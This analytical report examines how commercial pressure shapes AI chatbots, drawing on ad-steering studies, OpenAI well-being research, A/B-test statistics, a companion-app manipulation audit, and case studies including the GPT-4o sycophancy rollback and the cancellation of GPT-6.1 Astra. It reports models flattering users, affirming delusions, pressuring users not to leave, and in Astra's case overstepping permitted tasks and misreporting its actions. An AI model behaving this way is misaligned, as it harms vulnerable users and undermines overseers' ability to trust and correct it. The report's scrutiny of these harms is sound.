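The paper's title credits the table, but the request asked the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Another request, which told the model to choose the cheapest flight with a suitable schedule, did nearly as well, at 2.4%. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser, without naming a criterion, left the rate at 20.1%. The instruction about price therefore probably accounts for much of the effect. A clear criterion from the user can override a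 sponsor, but people often ask a chatbot for advice because they don't yet know what their criterion should be. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching the technique in schools, but concede that it won't help the person in debt, who can't shop around.

### Does this apply to ChatGPT?

All these experiments put the sponsor in the model's instructions or its answers, and OpenAI says it does neither. The experiments therefore show what would probably happen if OpenAI removed this separation, and how much it could gain. They are not evidence that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers today. In the book experiment, persuasion led to 34 more sponsored choices per 100 shoppers than placing the sponsored book first did. An advertiser who pays by the result would pay for those extra sales, so OpenAI gives up revenue by keeping its promise, and it gives up more as its ad business grows.

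Even when ads are kept separate from answers, a labelled ad for a payday lender could appear under an honest answer about debt. OpenAI doesn't include debt in its examples of sensitive topics, although it says it will be careful about which advertisers it admits.

Public information about the system fits OpenAI's account. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*, OpenAI executive Assad Awan has described ads as visually and technically separate from the model's answers. AI Beat (2026) summarises an outside analysis of the data that ChatGPT sends to a user's browser, which found that ads arrive as distinct units in the same stream as the text. This shows that the ad and the answer are separate when they reach the user, but not what information the model had when it wrote the answer. The ad system certainly reads the conversation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's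 LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI now uses a custom language model to interpret what users want over several messages and run auctions among advertisers. OpenAI's promise depends on no information passing from the ad system to the model that writes the answers.

A sponsor could also influence a chatbot's answer without being named to the model that writes it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) split a simulated shopping assistant into one part that asked the customer a question and another that recommended a product without knowing who the sponsor was. When the first part was instructed to ask only about the sponsor's strong point and leave out its rival's, the second chose the sponsored product in 70% of 40 cases, up from 40% after a neutral question. For example, a shopper who cares most about sound might be asked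 only whether comfort matters more than battery life, and an honest answer could lead even an unbiased recommender to the wrong headphones. The customers were simulated, and merely telling the first part that the platform would profit changed nothing, so the study demonstrates a weakness but not that anyone exploits it.

Advertising could also influence answers through training. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of a model and counts ad revenue as a success metric. If one version tends to steer conversations towards things people can buy, it will win the test and OpenAI will release it. The need to sell ads will then have shaped all of the model's answers, even though no ad influenced any particular one.

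### What would count as proof

OpenAI's published evidence can't settle whether ads stay separate from answers. In March the company reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. Those measures are sensible for tracking whether visible ads annoy people, but trust could stay high even if ads were influencing the answers. Most people in the book experiment didn't notice the steering, and hidden ads raised the ratings in the study by Tang and colleagues.

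A better test would compare answers directly. OpenAI could pause randomly chosen advertisers' campaigns for a week and compare how often ChatGPT recommends their products with how often it recommends those of advertisers whose campaigns are still running. If ads don't influence answers, the two rates should match apart from chance. To detect a rise in recommendations from 10% to 11% of relevant answers, the company would need about 15,000 answers in each group, which it could collect quickly. Outsiders could attempt a rougher version with pairs of free accounts, one with ads and one opted out, provided that both get the same model, but they would have to guess which of more than 100,000 advertisers to look at.

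Such a test would catch favouritism towards particular advertisers, but not a general drift towards shopping, which would affect both groups equally. To detect that drift, auditors would need to see the reward signals used in training and the full text the model receives before it answers, including any instructions about follow-up questions. They would also need the records of past A/B tests, to check whether anyone had counted ad revenue in favour of a new version of the model. OpenAI has said it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, so auditors would have to repeat this work whenever the ad format or the model changed.

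## Measurements of harm among real users

OpenAI has records of what people type to ChatGPT but usually none of what happens to them after they close the app. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that OpenAI researchers carried out to learn more, one of existing users and one a month-long experiment with the MIT Media Lab.

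The first study compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. A language model searched over 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone by a pet name. Each sign was rare or absent for most of the 6,000 or so power users who spoke mainly English. The signs were common in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Any harm to such a small group would barely change an average over all users.

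The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a survey. Power users were slightly more likely than the other group to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The replies may not be typical even of voice users, because people could ignore the survey and it appeared only on the website, whereas voice mode had started out on phones.

Voice conversations showed most of the emotional signs three to ten times as often as typed ones. A human-sounding voice might draw people into emotional talk, or people who want emotional conversations might tend to choose voice. The researchers concluded the latter, because they found no clear difference of this kind in the experiment, where they assigned who used voice.

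### What the month-long trial randomised

The experiment recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and received $100 for completing the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or whatever they chose. This made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

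*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the main paper on the trial, found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Phang and colleagues reported less loneliness and dependence among voice users than text users, but only after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment weakens the comparison, because the kind of chatbot may affect how long people talk. For example, if almost anyone would talk to an engaging voice for an hour, but only very lonely people would use text that long, then among hour-long users, the text users would be lonelier to begin with.

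The trial found no significant effect of the conditions, but it could have missed one because the groups were small and most participants did little more than the required five minutes a day. Participants ended the month a little less lonely on average and also socialised less, but they all used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

The result that worried people most was that participants who used ChatGPT longest saw other people less by the end of the trial and had become more dependent on the chatbot. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT and the trial did not assign usage time at random. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.22, so time spent accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change.

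Long sessions may have replaced time with friends. People who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot more, but Fang and colleagues adjusted for that and still found a link between heavier use and less socialising, so earlier isolation probably doesn't explain all of it. The adjustment can't account for what happened to people during the month. Someone who quarrelled with a friend in the second week might have turned to the chatbot for company, and someone who lost a job might have talked to it more and gone out less.

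The trial could also have missed harm. More than 60% of recruits did not finish, and if some left because they felt worse, the results exclude them. Phang and colleagues add that 28 days may be too short to show a change. They also expect that assigning topics and voices reduced emotional use of the chatbot, because they think such use is mostly voluntary.

To find out whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to change how much people use the chatbot, for example by reminding a random half of heavy users to take breaks and comparing the two halves later. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which excerpts a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's safety researchers considered such reminders after the study. Three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea stalled for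 months. The criticism of the study was fair, but a break reminder is a precaution that takes little effort, and testing one would have produced better evidence.

Phang and colleagues believe users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. This rule is sensible, but it makes research into harm slower than ordinary product testing. Applied consistently, it would also seem to cover an A/B test of a warmer personality, such as the one OpenAI ran before releasing its flattering GPT-4o update.

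### How many users show signs of a crisis

For a long time, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation but not for self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the same investigation. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, and the numbers of people below are based on that figure.

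| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers don't add up to a total.

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each sign, checked them with outside clinicians, and used a detection system to look for the signs in conversations. Because these conditions are so rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose 300 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects 240 of them. If it also wrongly flags 460 of the other 999,700, it will flag 700 in a million, or 0.07%. Two-thirds of those flags would be wrong, even though the system classified 99.95% of unaffected people correctly. OpenAI warns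 of false positives but gives no error rates. The system can also miss people who never mention their symptoms, so the true figure could be higher or lower than the reported one.

Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because many of those counted would have been ill anyway and some may have got useful advice. OpenAI therefore also measured the chatbot's answers, and estimated that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards in these conversations. Clinicians who reviewed over 1,800 answers found a smaller improvement of 39% to 52%, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o and used deliberately difficult cases. They agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. Guessing would have produced 50% agreement if acceptable and unacceptable answers were equally common.

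OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates of how many users are affected. If the 2025 shares still held among 1.2 billion weekly users, about 840,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million heightened attachment. But the model has changed several times since then, so the shares may have changed.

OpenAI's later figures mostly describe the chatbot's answers or the company's own actions. For instance, OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which help the model recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without them, so the summaries probably lose the company little business. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that it referred over 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Without a breakdown,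 nobody can tell whether an increase in that number would mean more danger, better detection or a lower threshold for calling the police.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's researchers, looked for a wider range of harm. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot could weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, or wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent unchanged. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential for such harm, but the rate was higher on personal subjects, and the potential for harm became more common over time.

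That figure counts conversations, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's, which counts people. If the risk arose at random in one conversation in 1,000, someone who had 100 conversations would have about a 10% chance of encountering it at least once. Users also gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential for harm, so training on approval may be dangerous with real users as well as simulated ones.

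### What a launch test can detect

An A/B test avoids the main weakness of these studies because users don't choose which version they get. But it is difficult to run because it needs a large number of them.

Companies often design a test with 5% significance and 80% power. The first means that an update with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm. The second means that a real change of the chosen size has an 80% chance of showing up. To compare a share p₁ in the old version with p₂ in the new one, each group needs about

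n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 7.85 follows from the two chosen percentages.

Suppose an update raises the share of users who return the next day from 50% to 51%. To detect this change, a test needs about 39,000 people in each group. Suppose the same update also raises the share who show signs of psychosis or mania by a tenth, from 0.07% to 0.077%. Because that difference is only 0.007 percentage points, the test needs about 2.35 million people in each group to detect it, 60 times as many.

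With 39,000 people in each group, the company would expect about 27 people to show signs of crisis under the old version and 30 under the new one. Chance alone often produces a larger gap. The test would detect the increase only about 6% of the time, hardly more often than it would flag a harmless update. A test of this size would reliably detect an increase only if the rate of crises almost doubled. A product manager could truthfully report a clear gain in daily return and no statistically significant change in harm. If the company released the same update to 1.2 billion weekly users, about 84,000 more people would show signs of crisis each week.

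A company the size of OpenAI could run the larger test, since two groups of 2.35 million come to about 0.4% of its weekly users. A smaller company couldn't recruit that many. The test would expose about 165 additional people to a crisis, which is a serious objection, but releasing the update without the test would expose far more.

Detection errors make the problem worse. In the example where two-thirds of the flags were wrong, a 10% increase in genuine cases would raise the number of flags by only 3.4%, so each group would need about 19 million people. Better detection can therefore save more users from exposure than a longer test would. The company could also focus on heavy users. If 0.7% of them were in crisis, ten times the average, it could detect a 10% increase in that rate with about 234,000 people in each group. It could also track something more common that tends to precede harm,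 such as the chatbot agreeing with a delusion, if it had first shown that the two were connected.

### The staff who read the chats

People have to check what an automated detector flags. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also says a "small team" reviews chats about harming others.

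OpenAI defends limited human review on grounds of privacy. In a post about protecting users' conversations, it said it would build fully automated systems to detect safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". Many people would not want a stranger reading what they told a chatbot about their marriage. But this defence is about who should read the chats, and doesn't address the complaint that the people who do read them can't keep up.

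In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day that year, according to United Nations University, so about 1.25 million a day would need attention. If each reviewer read one message a minute for eight hours a day, reading them all would take about 2,600 reviewers. Giving each person any help would take many more.

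Measurement takes far fewer people. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged chats and find that 400 are genuine, they can estimate that 40% of all flags are correct, give or take three percentage points. A handful of people could do that in a week. Measuring how many genuine cases the detector misses is much harder. If it misses one in every 5,000 unflagged chats, reviewers would have to read about 500,000 to find 100. A small team with a backlog of urgent cases is unlikely to do this, so the company may know fairly well how often its detector raises false alarms but have little idea how many genuine cases it misses.

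OpenAI has used AI models to look for problems across millions of conversations, and reports that they found some that users apparently hadn't noticed. Companies can use this method to search for harms that nobody had listed in advance. Human reviewers still have to check a sample, because a reviewing model similar to the chatbot's may fail to recognize the same problems.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

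Outsiders can test a chatbot by posing as users. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, did this with six apps that offer artificial friends or partners. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies.

In five of the six companion apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure to try to keep the user from leaving. Some companions complained that the user was going too soon, and others hinted at a secret or claimed to need the user. The rate was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, which, like Anthropic, is a for-profit company with a legal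 duty to a public purpose. A companion app can therefore let people leave without pressuring them, but one app isn't enough to show that its legal form made the difference.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people. After 15 minutes with a companion, each participant sent a goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. On average, people stayed another 16 seconds after the polite farewell and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". All five tactics kept people longer. They stayed out of curiosity or to object, not because they were enjoying the conversation, and in a sample of those who kept writing, 75% said again that they wanted to leave. The tactics would still have looked successful in an A/B test that measured time or messages.

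In a further experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them. But these reactions were strongest when the language was needy or coercive. Hinting at a secret kept people longest and provoked the fewest hostile replies, so customers' complaints would probably discourage needy or coercive farewells more than the most effective tactic.

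The audit can't show whether the companies intended any of this. A model could have learned clinging behaviour from romantic fiction, and the companies may not have tested for it. The simulated users also met each companion only briefly, so the audit doesn't show how a companion responds to someone who has talked to it every night for a year.

Other outside tests have similar limits. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group, Common Sense Media, found failures in five key areas. Such a test can show that a teenager could get a bad answer, but not how many teenagers do.

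### What only the company can check

Outsiders would need a random sample of real conversations and the detector's error rates to count the people affected. To learn whether an update caused harm, they would need the results of its A/B test, including how many people took part and which harms staff looked for. Volunteers can donate their chat histories, but those who do may be unusually worried about the chatbot or fond of it.

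OpenAI published the instructions for the classifiers in its study with MIT, so other researchers can apply the same definitions to their own data, but they can't repeat the measurements on ChatGPT's users. Public authorities can demand more information than OpenAI publishes. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that several American states subpoenaed the company over the safety of its users.

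OpenAI doesn't have some of the missing evidence either. If a heavy user stops writing, it usually can't tell whether that person recovered, switched to Claude or went into hospital. Researchers could find out by linking users' chats to later surveys or medical records, with their consent. OpenAI also plans to encrypt messages so that even its own staff can't read them. That would protect users' privacy, but investigators might then be unable to check the detector's counts against actual conversations unless some users volunteered their chats.

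## Case reports: four decisions to release or hold back

Measurements can show that a chatbot may be doing harm, but the company still has to decide how to respond. In four cases, journalists and the companies have published enough to reconstruct much of what happened. OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter users, and withdrew it within days. Meta approved rules that let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. OpenAI announced an erotic version of ChatGPT and later shelved it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a new model shortly before launch.

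### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and compared those in A/B tests. A version called HH internally won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to the New York Times for an investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted.

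OpenAI later concluded that HH's new thumbs-up signal, together with changes to the chatbot's memory and the freshness of its data, had weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. Each change had looked good on its own. For example, if a blunt answer outscored a flattering one by 6 points and each of three changes narrowed the gap by 3, the blunt answer would still lead after any one change, but the flattering answer would lead by 3 after all three.

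Before the release, a team called Model Behavior, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to HH at length. A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off to them because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

OpenAI and the Times differ on how clearly staff identified the problem. OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but that it "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. That phrase could mean that testers didn't report sycophancy, or that nobody had asked them to look for it. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

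Both accounts could be literally true, since a team can complain about flattery on Slack and then write in its test report that the tone is wrong. But they point to different remedies. If nobody recognised the problem, OpenAI mainly needed better tests, which would be only part of the answer if staff had named the problem and the people in charge went ahead anyway. The employees were speaking after a scandal, when people tend to remember having been right, and OpenAI was defending itself. The Slack channel probably existed, because three people described it and nothing in OpenAI's account contradicts them. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the word "sycophancy" reached whoever made the decision, a question that a decision record would have settled.

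Neither account names that person. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. By then, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. OpenAI says it chose between good test results and the "subjective flags" of its expert testers, and launched the update because the users who tried it responded well.

That reasoning is understandable, because experienced testers must sometimes dislike a version that turns out to be fine. But the A/B results were poor evidence against the testers' judgment, because a chatbot that was only more flattering would probably have done as well as one that was better. OpenAI could have built a test to distinguish the two. Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. Another warning came in March, when Altman and other leaders received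 a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

Complaints from users forced OpenAI to reverse its decision. HH reached everyone on Friday 25 April, and the complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

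The restored version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI called its answers more balanced, but GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had publicly called too sycophantic. According to the Times, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT kept agreeing with some users' delusions through the spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to it, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases suggest that the rollback dealt with the public embarrassment more completely than with the harm, though they don't establish how many crises the flattery caused or which version each person was using.

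OpenAI also promised to formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to block a launch over problems such as deception or personality even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. Under these rules, the testers' unease about HH could have been enough to stop its launch. However, OpenAI didn't say who could block a launch if the product team disagreed.

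In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusions more. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

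Staff had seen in April that a more flattering chatbot brings people back, and now they had about ten weeks to reach the memo's growth target. If the memo had also set a guardrail metric for sycophancy, staff would have known which ways of reaching the target were off limits, but the Times doesn't mention one. The memo had other goals that the Times doesn't describe, and a growth target doesn't prove that anyone weakened a safeguard.

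### Meta's rules for romantic chats with children

Meta's case concerns a rule, which can affect many releases at once. Its staff and contractors used a document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", to judge which answers were acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots for Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Reuters reviewed the document in August 2025, and Global News published the Reuters report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

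The standards allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to praise a child's looks, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed it to write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent stories about real people if it added that the stories were untrue. Rules like these shape a model indirectly, through the ratings used to train it. If contractors must rate a flirtatious answer to a child as acceptable, training does little to discourage such answers.

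According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company should never have allowed such conversations. He said Meta's policies already prohibited them but conceded that the company had enforced the ban inconsistently.

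The description "erroneous" seems doubtful. Somebody had written a rule permitting certain remarks, a second rule forbidding worse ones about younger children, and examples of both. That looks more like a deliberate attempt to draw a line than a bad example that slipped past everyone in a long document. Perhaps the people drawing the line concentrated so hard on the worst behaviour they could tolerate that they stopped asking whether a chatbot should flirt with children at all. The document contained a warning that the standards didn't necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" answers.

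Meta may also have carried over habits from its older business of deciding which posts to remove. Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it oneself. A permissive rule is easier to defend for users' posts than for the output of a company's own chatbot.

The approvals show that review by several departments, including by the chief ethicist, failed to keep the passages out. Each reviewer may have relied on the others to catch the problem, a weakness that critics have also seen in banks' three lines of defence. But the approvals prove less than many critics assumed, because someone can sign off on 200 pages without reading every example, and the chief ethicist may have objected to these passages and lost.

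Reuters did not report any objection from inside the company, but people outside had raised concerns. In September 2023, US senator Edward Markey (2025) asked Meta to keep its chatbots away from minors and warned that it was "rushing out a product prematurely". He also asked whether it had studied the emotional effects of chatbots on young people, a question he says Meta ignored. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with teenagers. Meta did not remove the passages until August 2025, after Reuters sent it questions.

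Meta said it was revising the rest of the document but declined to release the new version. Stone said other passages Reuters had asked about remained unchanged. In September, Markey asked the company how it chose and approved the examples, and whether its red team, the staff who attack a product to find its weaknesses, could see the standards. Outsiders would need those answers to tell whether Meta had changed how it chooses and approves examples or had only edited the document.

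The published material doesn't show that anyone at Meta weighed revenue against children's safety. Meta may have had a commercial motive, since it makes most of its money from advertising and a flirtatious chatbot might keep teenagers talking. But it could also have written the same rule out of carelessness, or to avoid a chatbot that refuses too much. The case is good evidence that Meta's review failed, but it does little to show why.

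### ChatGPT's erotic "adult mode"

OpenAI's staff were arguing about erotic chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's language model, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She thought supplying Replika was risky, but some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger later told the Times that some of the harm to users had been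 foreseen.

Altman reopened the question in October 2025, when he announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". This is a serious argument, because an adult who wants an erotic story harms nobody by reading one, and smaller companies that attract less scrutiny already sell AI-generated erotica, so a refusal may just send the customer to one of them. As a further reason, Altman suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

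Hours before Altman's post, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on mental health and technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists six members, though press reports in March 2026 counted eight. The members would advise the company and help it define healthy use of AI, while OpenAI would "remain responsible for the decisions we make". The council had already met in person the week before. OpenAI said it would ask the members how erotica might affect users' well-being, but Altman had already announced that erotica was coming. He hadn't warned employees about the post, which annoyed some of them.

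In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council, and every member opposed the plan. They argued that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". According to The Decoder, the company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite such concerns. Employees also feared that people would use the feature compulsively, drift towards more extreme material, and neglect real relationships.

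The argument for adult freedom depends on knowing who is an adult. OpenAI planned to estimate each user's age from their behaviour instead of checking identity documents. At one point the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would give about 12 million of them access to the feature, though not all would look for it. An error rate of 1% would still give a million minors access. The simplest way to lower the rate would be to treat every user of uncertain age as a minor, but that would lock out more adults. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

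The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, gives an error rate of about 10%. That figure seems to cover all users, including adults the system mistook for minors, so the two numbers may not conflict.

OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, saying it had higher priorities but that adult mode was still coming. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely.

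By then, engineers who had spent years training models to avoid sexual content were finding it hard to make the models produce it reliably. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also wrote about illegal acts, and filters did not reliably catch that output. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the Financial Times. The Next Web thinks this objection may have been decisive. The Wall Street Journal had also made the council's opposition public that March, and families were already suing OpenAI over users' deaths.

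Nobody has shown which of these mattered most. The council's vote wasn't enough on its own, since OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months afterwards. The vote may have helped indirectly, by giving journalists a striking quotation and investors a reason to worry. The investors reportedly objected because the revenue was small, so their objection gives little reason to expect financial incentives to protect users. If erotica had promised billions, the same comparison of risk and reward might have favoured a launch.

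OpenAI said it would first carry out "long-term research" on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that the company cited a lack of hard evidence on those effects as a reason for the halt. That evidence was equally lacking in October, when Altman made the announcement. Research before any launch is still a real concession, but none of the reports describes a change in how OpenAI makes such decisions, and the council remained advisory.

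### GPT-6.1 Astra

Much more money depended on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had launched its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected a major improvement, especially on long tasks done without human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the launch.

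OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do and whether it reported truthfully what it had done.

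These faults are more dangerous together than apart. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to clear out one folder and it deletes three. The owner can restore the files that day if the agent admits this, but may not notice for months if it reports only that it tidied the folder.

Researchers inside the company had raised the concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The new model was also more persistent, which is partly what makes an agent useful. But when a persistent agent is blocked, it will try another route, sometimes one that nobody has authorised. So the persistence OpenAI wanted to sell was probably closely related to the behaviour that worried its researchers, much as warmth was to flattery in GPT-4o.

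OpenAI hasn't said who made the final decision. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. That procedure covers severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but the published reasons for shelving the model were deception and overreach, so it isn't clear that the group was involved. Jain explained the decision in public, but she may not have had the power to make it against Altman's wishes.

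One reason safety staff prevailed here, when the testers of GPT-4o had not, may be that they had test scores showing the new model was worse than the old one, while the GPT-4o testers had only an impression. The 2025 promise may also have helped, because deception was on the list of behaviours that OpenAI had said would block a launch. A third possible reason is that the likely victims included businesses, which notice when an agent exceeds its instructions and can cancel their contracts.

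OpenAI had also been under pressure for weeks. In August, it slowed some of its work after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and early signs that Astra might reach OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk. It announced the slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to carry on, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

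OpenAI therefore gave up an advantage while its main rival was still advancing. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models, and that the news broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer event. Economic models of companies in a race suggest that such decisions should be rare. But OpenAI lost less than the word "scrapped" implies, perhaps a month and a half, because it kept the underlying base model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

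Jackson doubts that OpenAI was calling its product dangerous as a publicity stunt to make it sound powerful, as sceptics might suspect, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. A newspaper also broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it, which counts against the theory. The timing could have helped OpenAI politically, though, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and the company could point to the restraint it had just shown.

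A more serious doubt is whether GPT-6 Astra was a suitable standard for comparison. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. If a new model only has to match the last one, a poor predecessor makes the test easier to pass. OpenAI may also use fixed limits, but the public explanation relied on a comparison with GPT-6 Astra.

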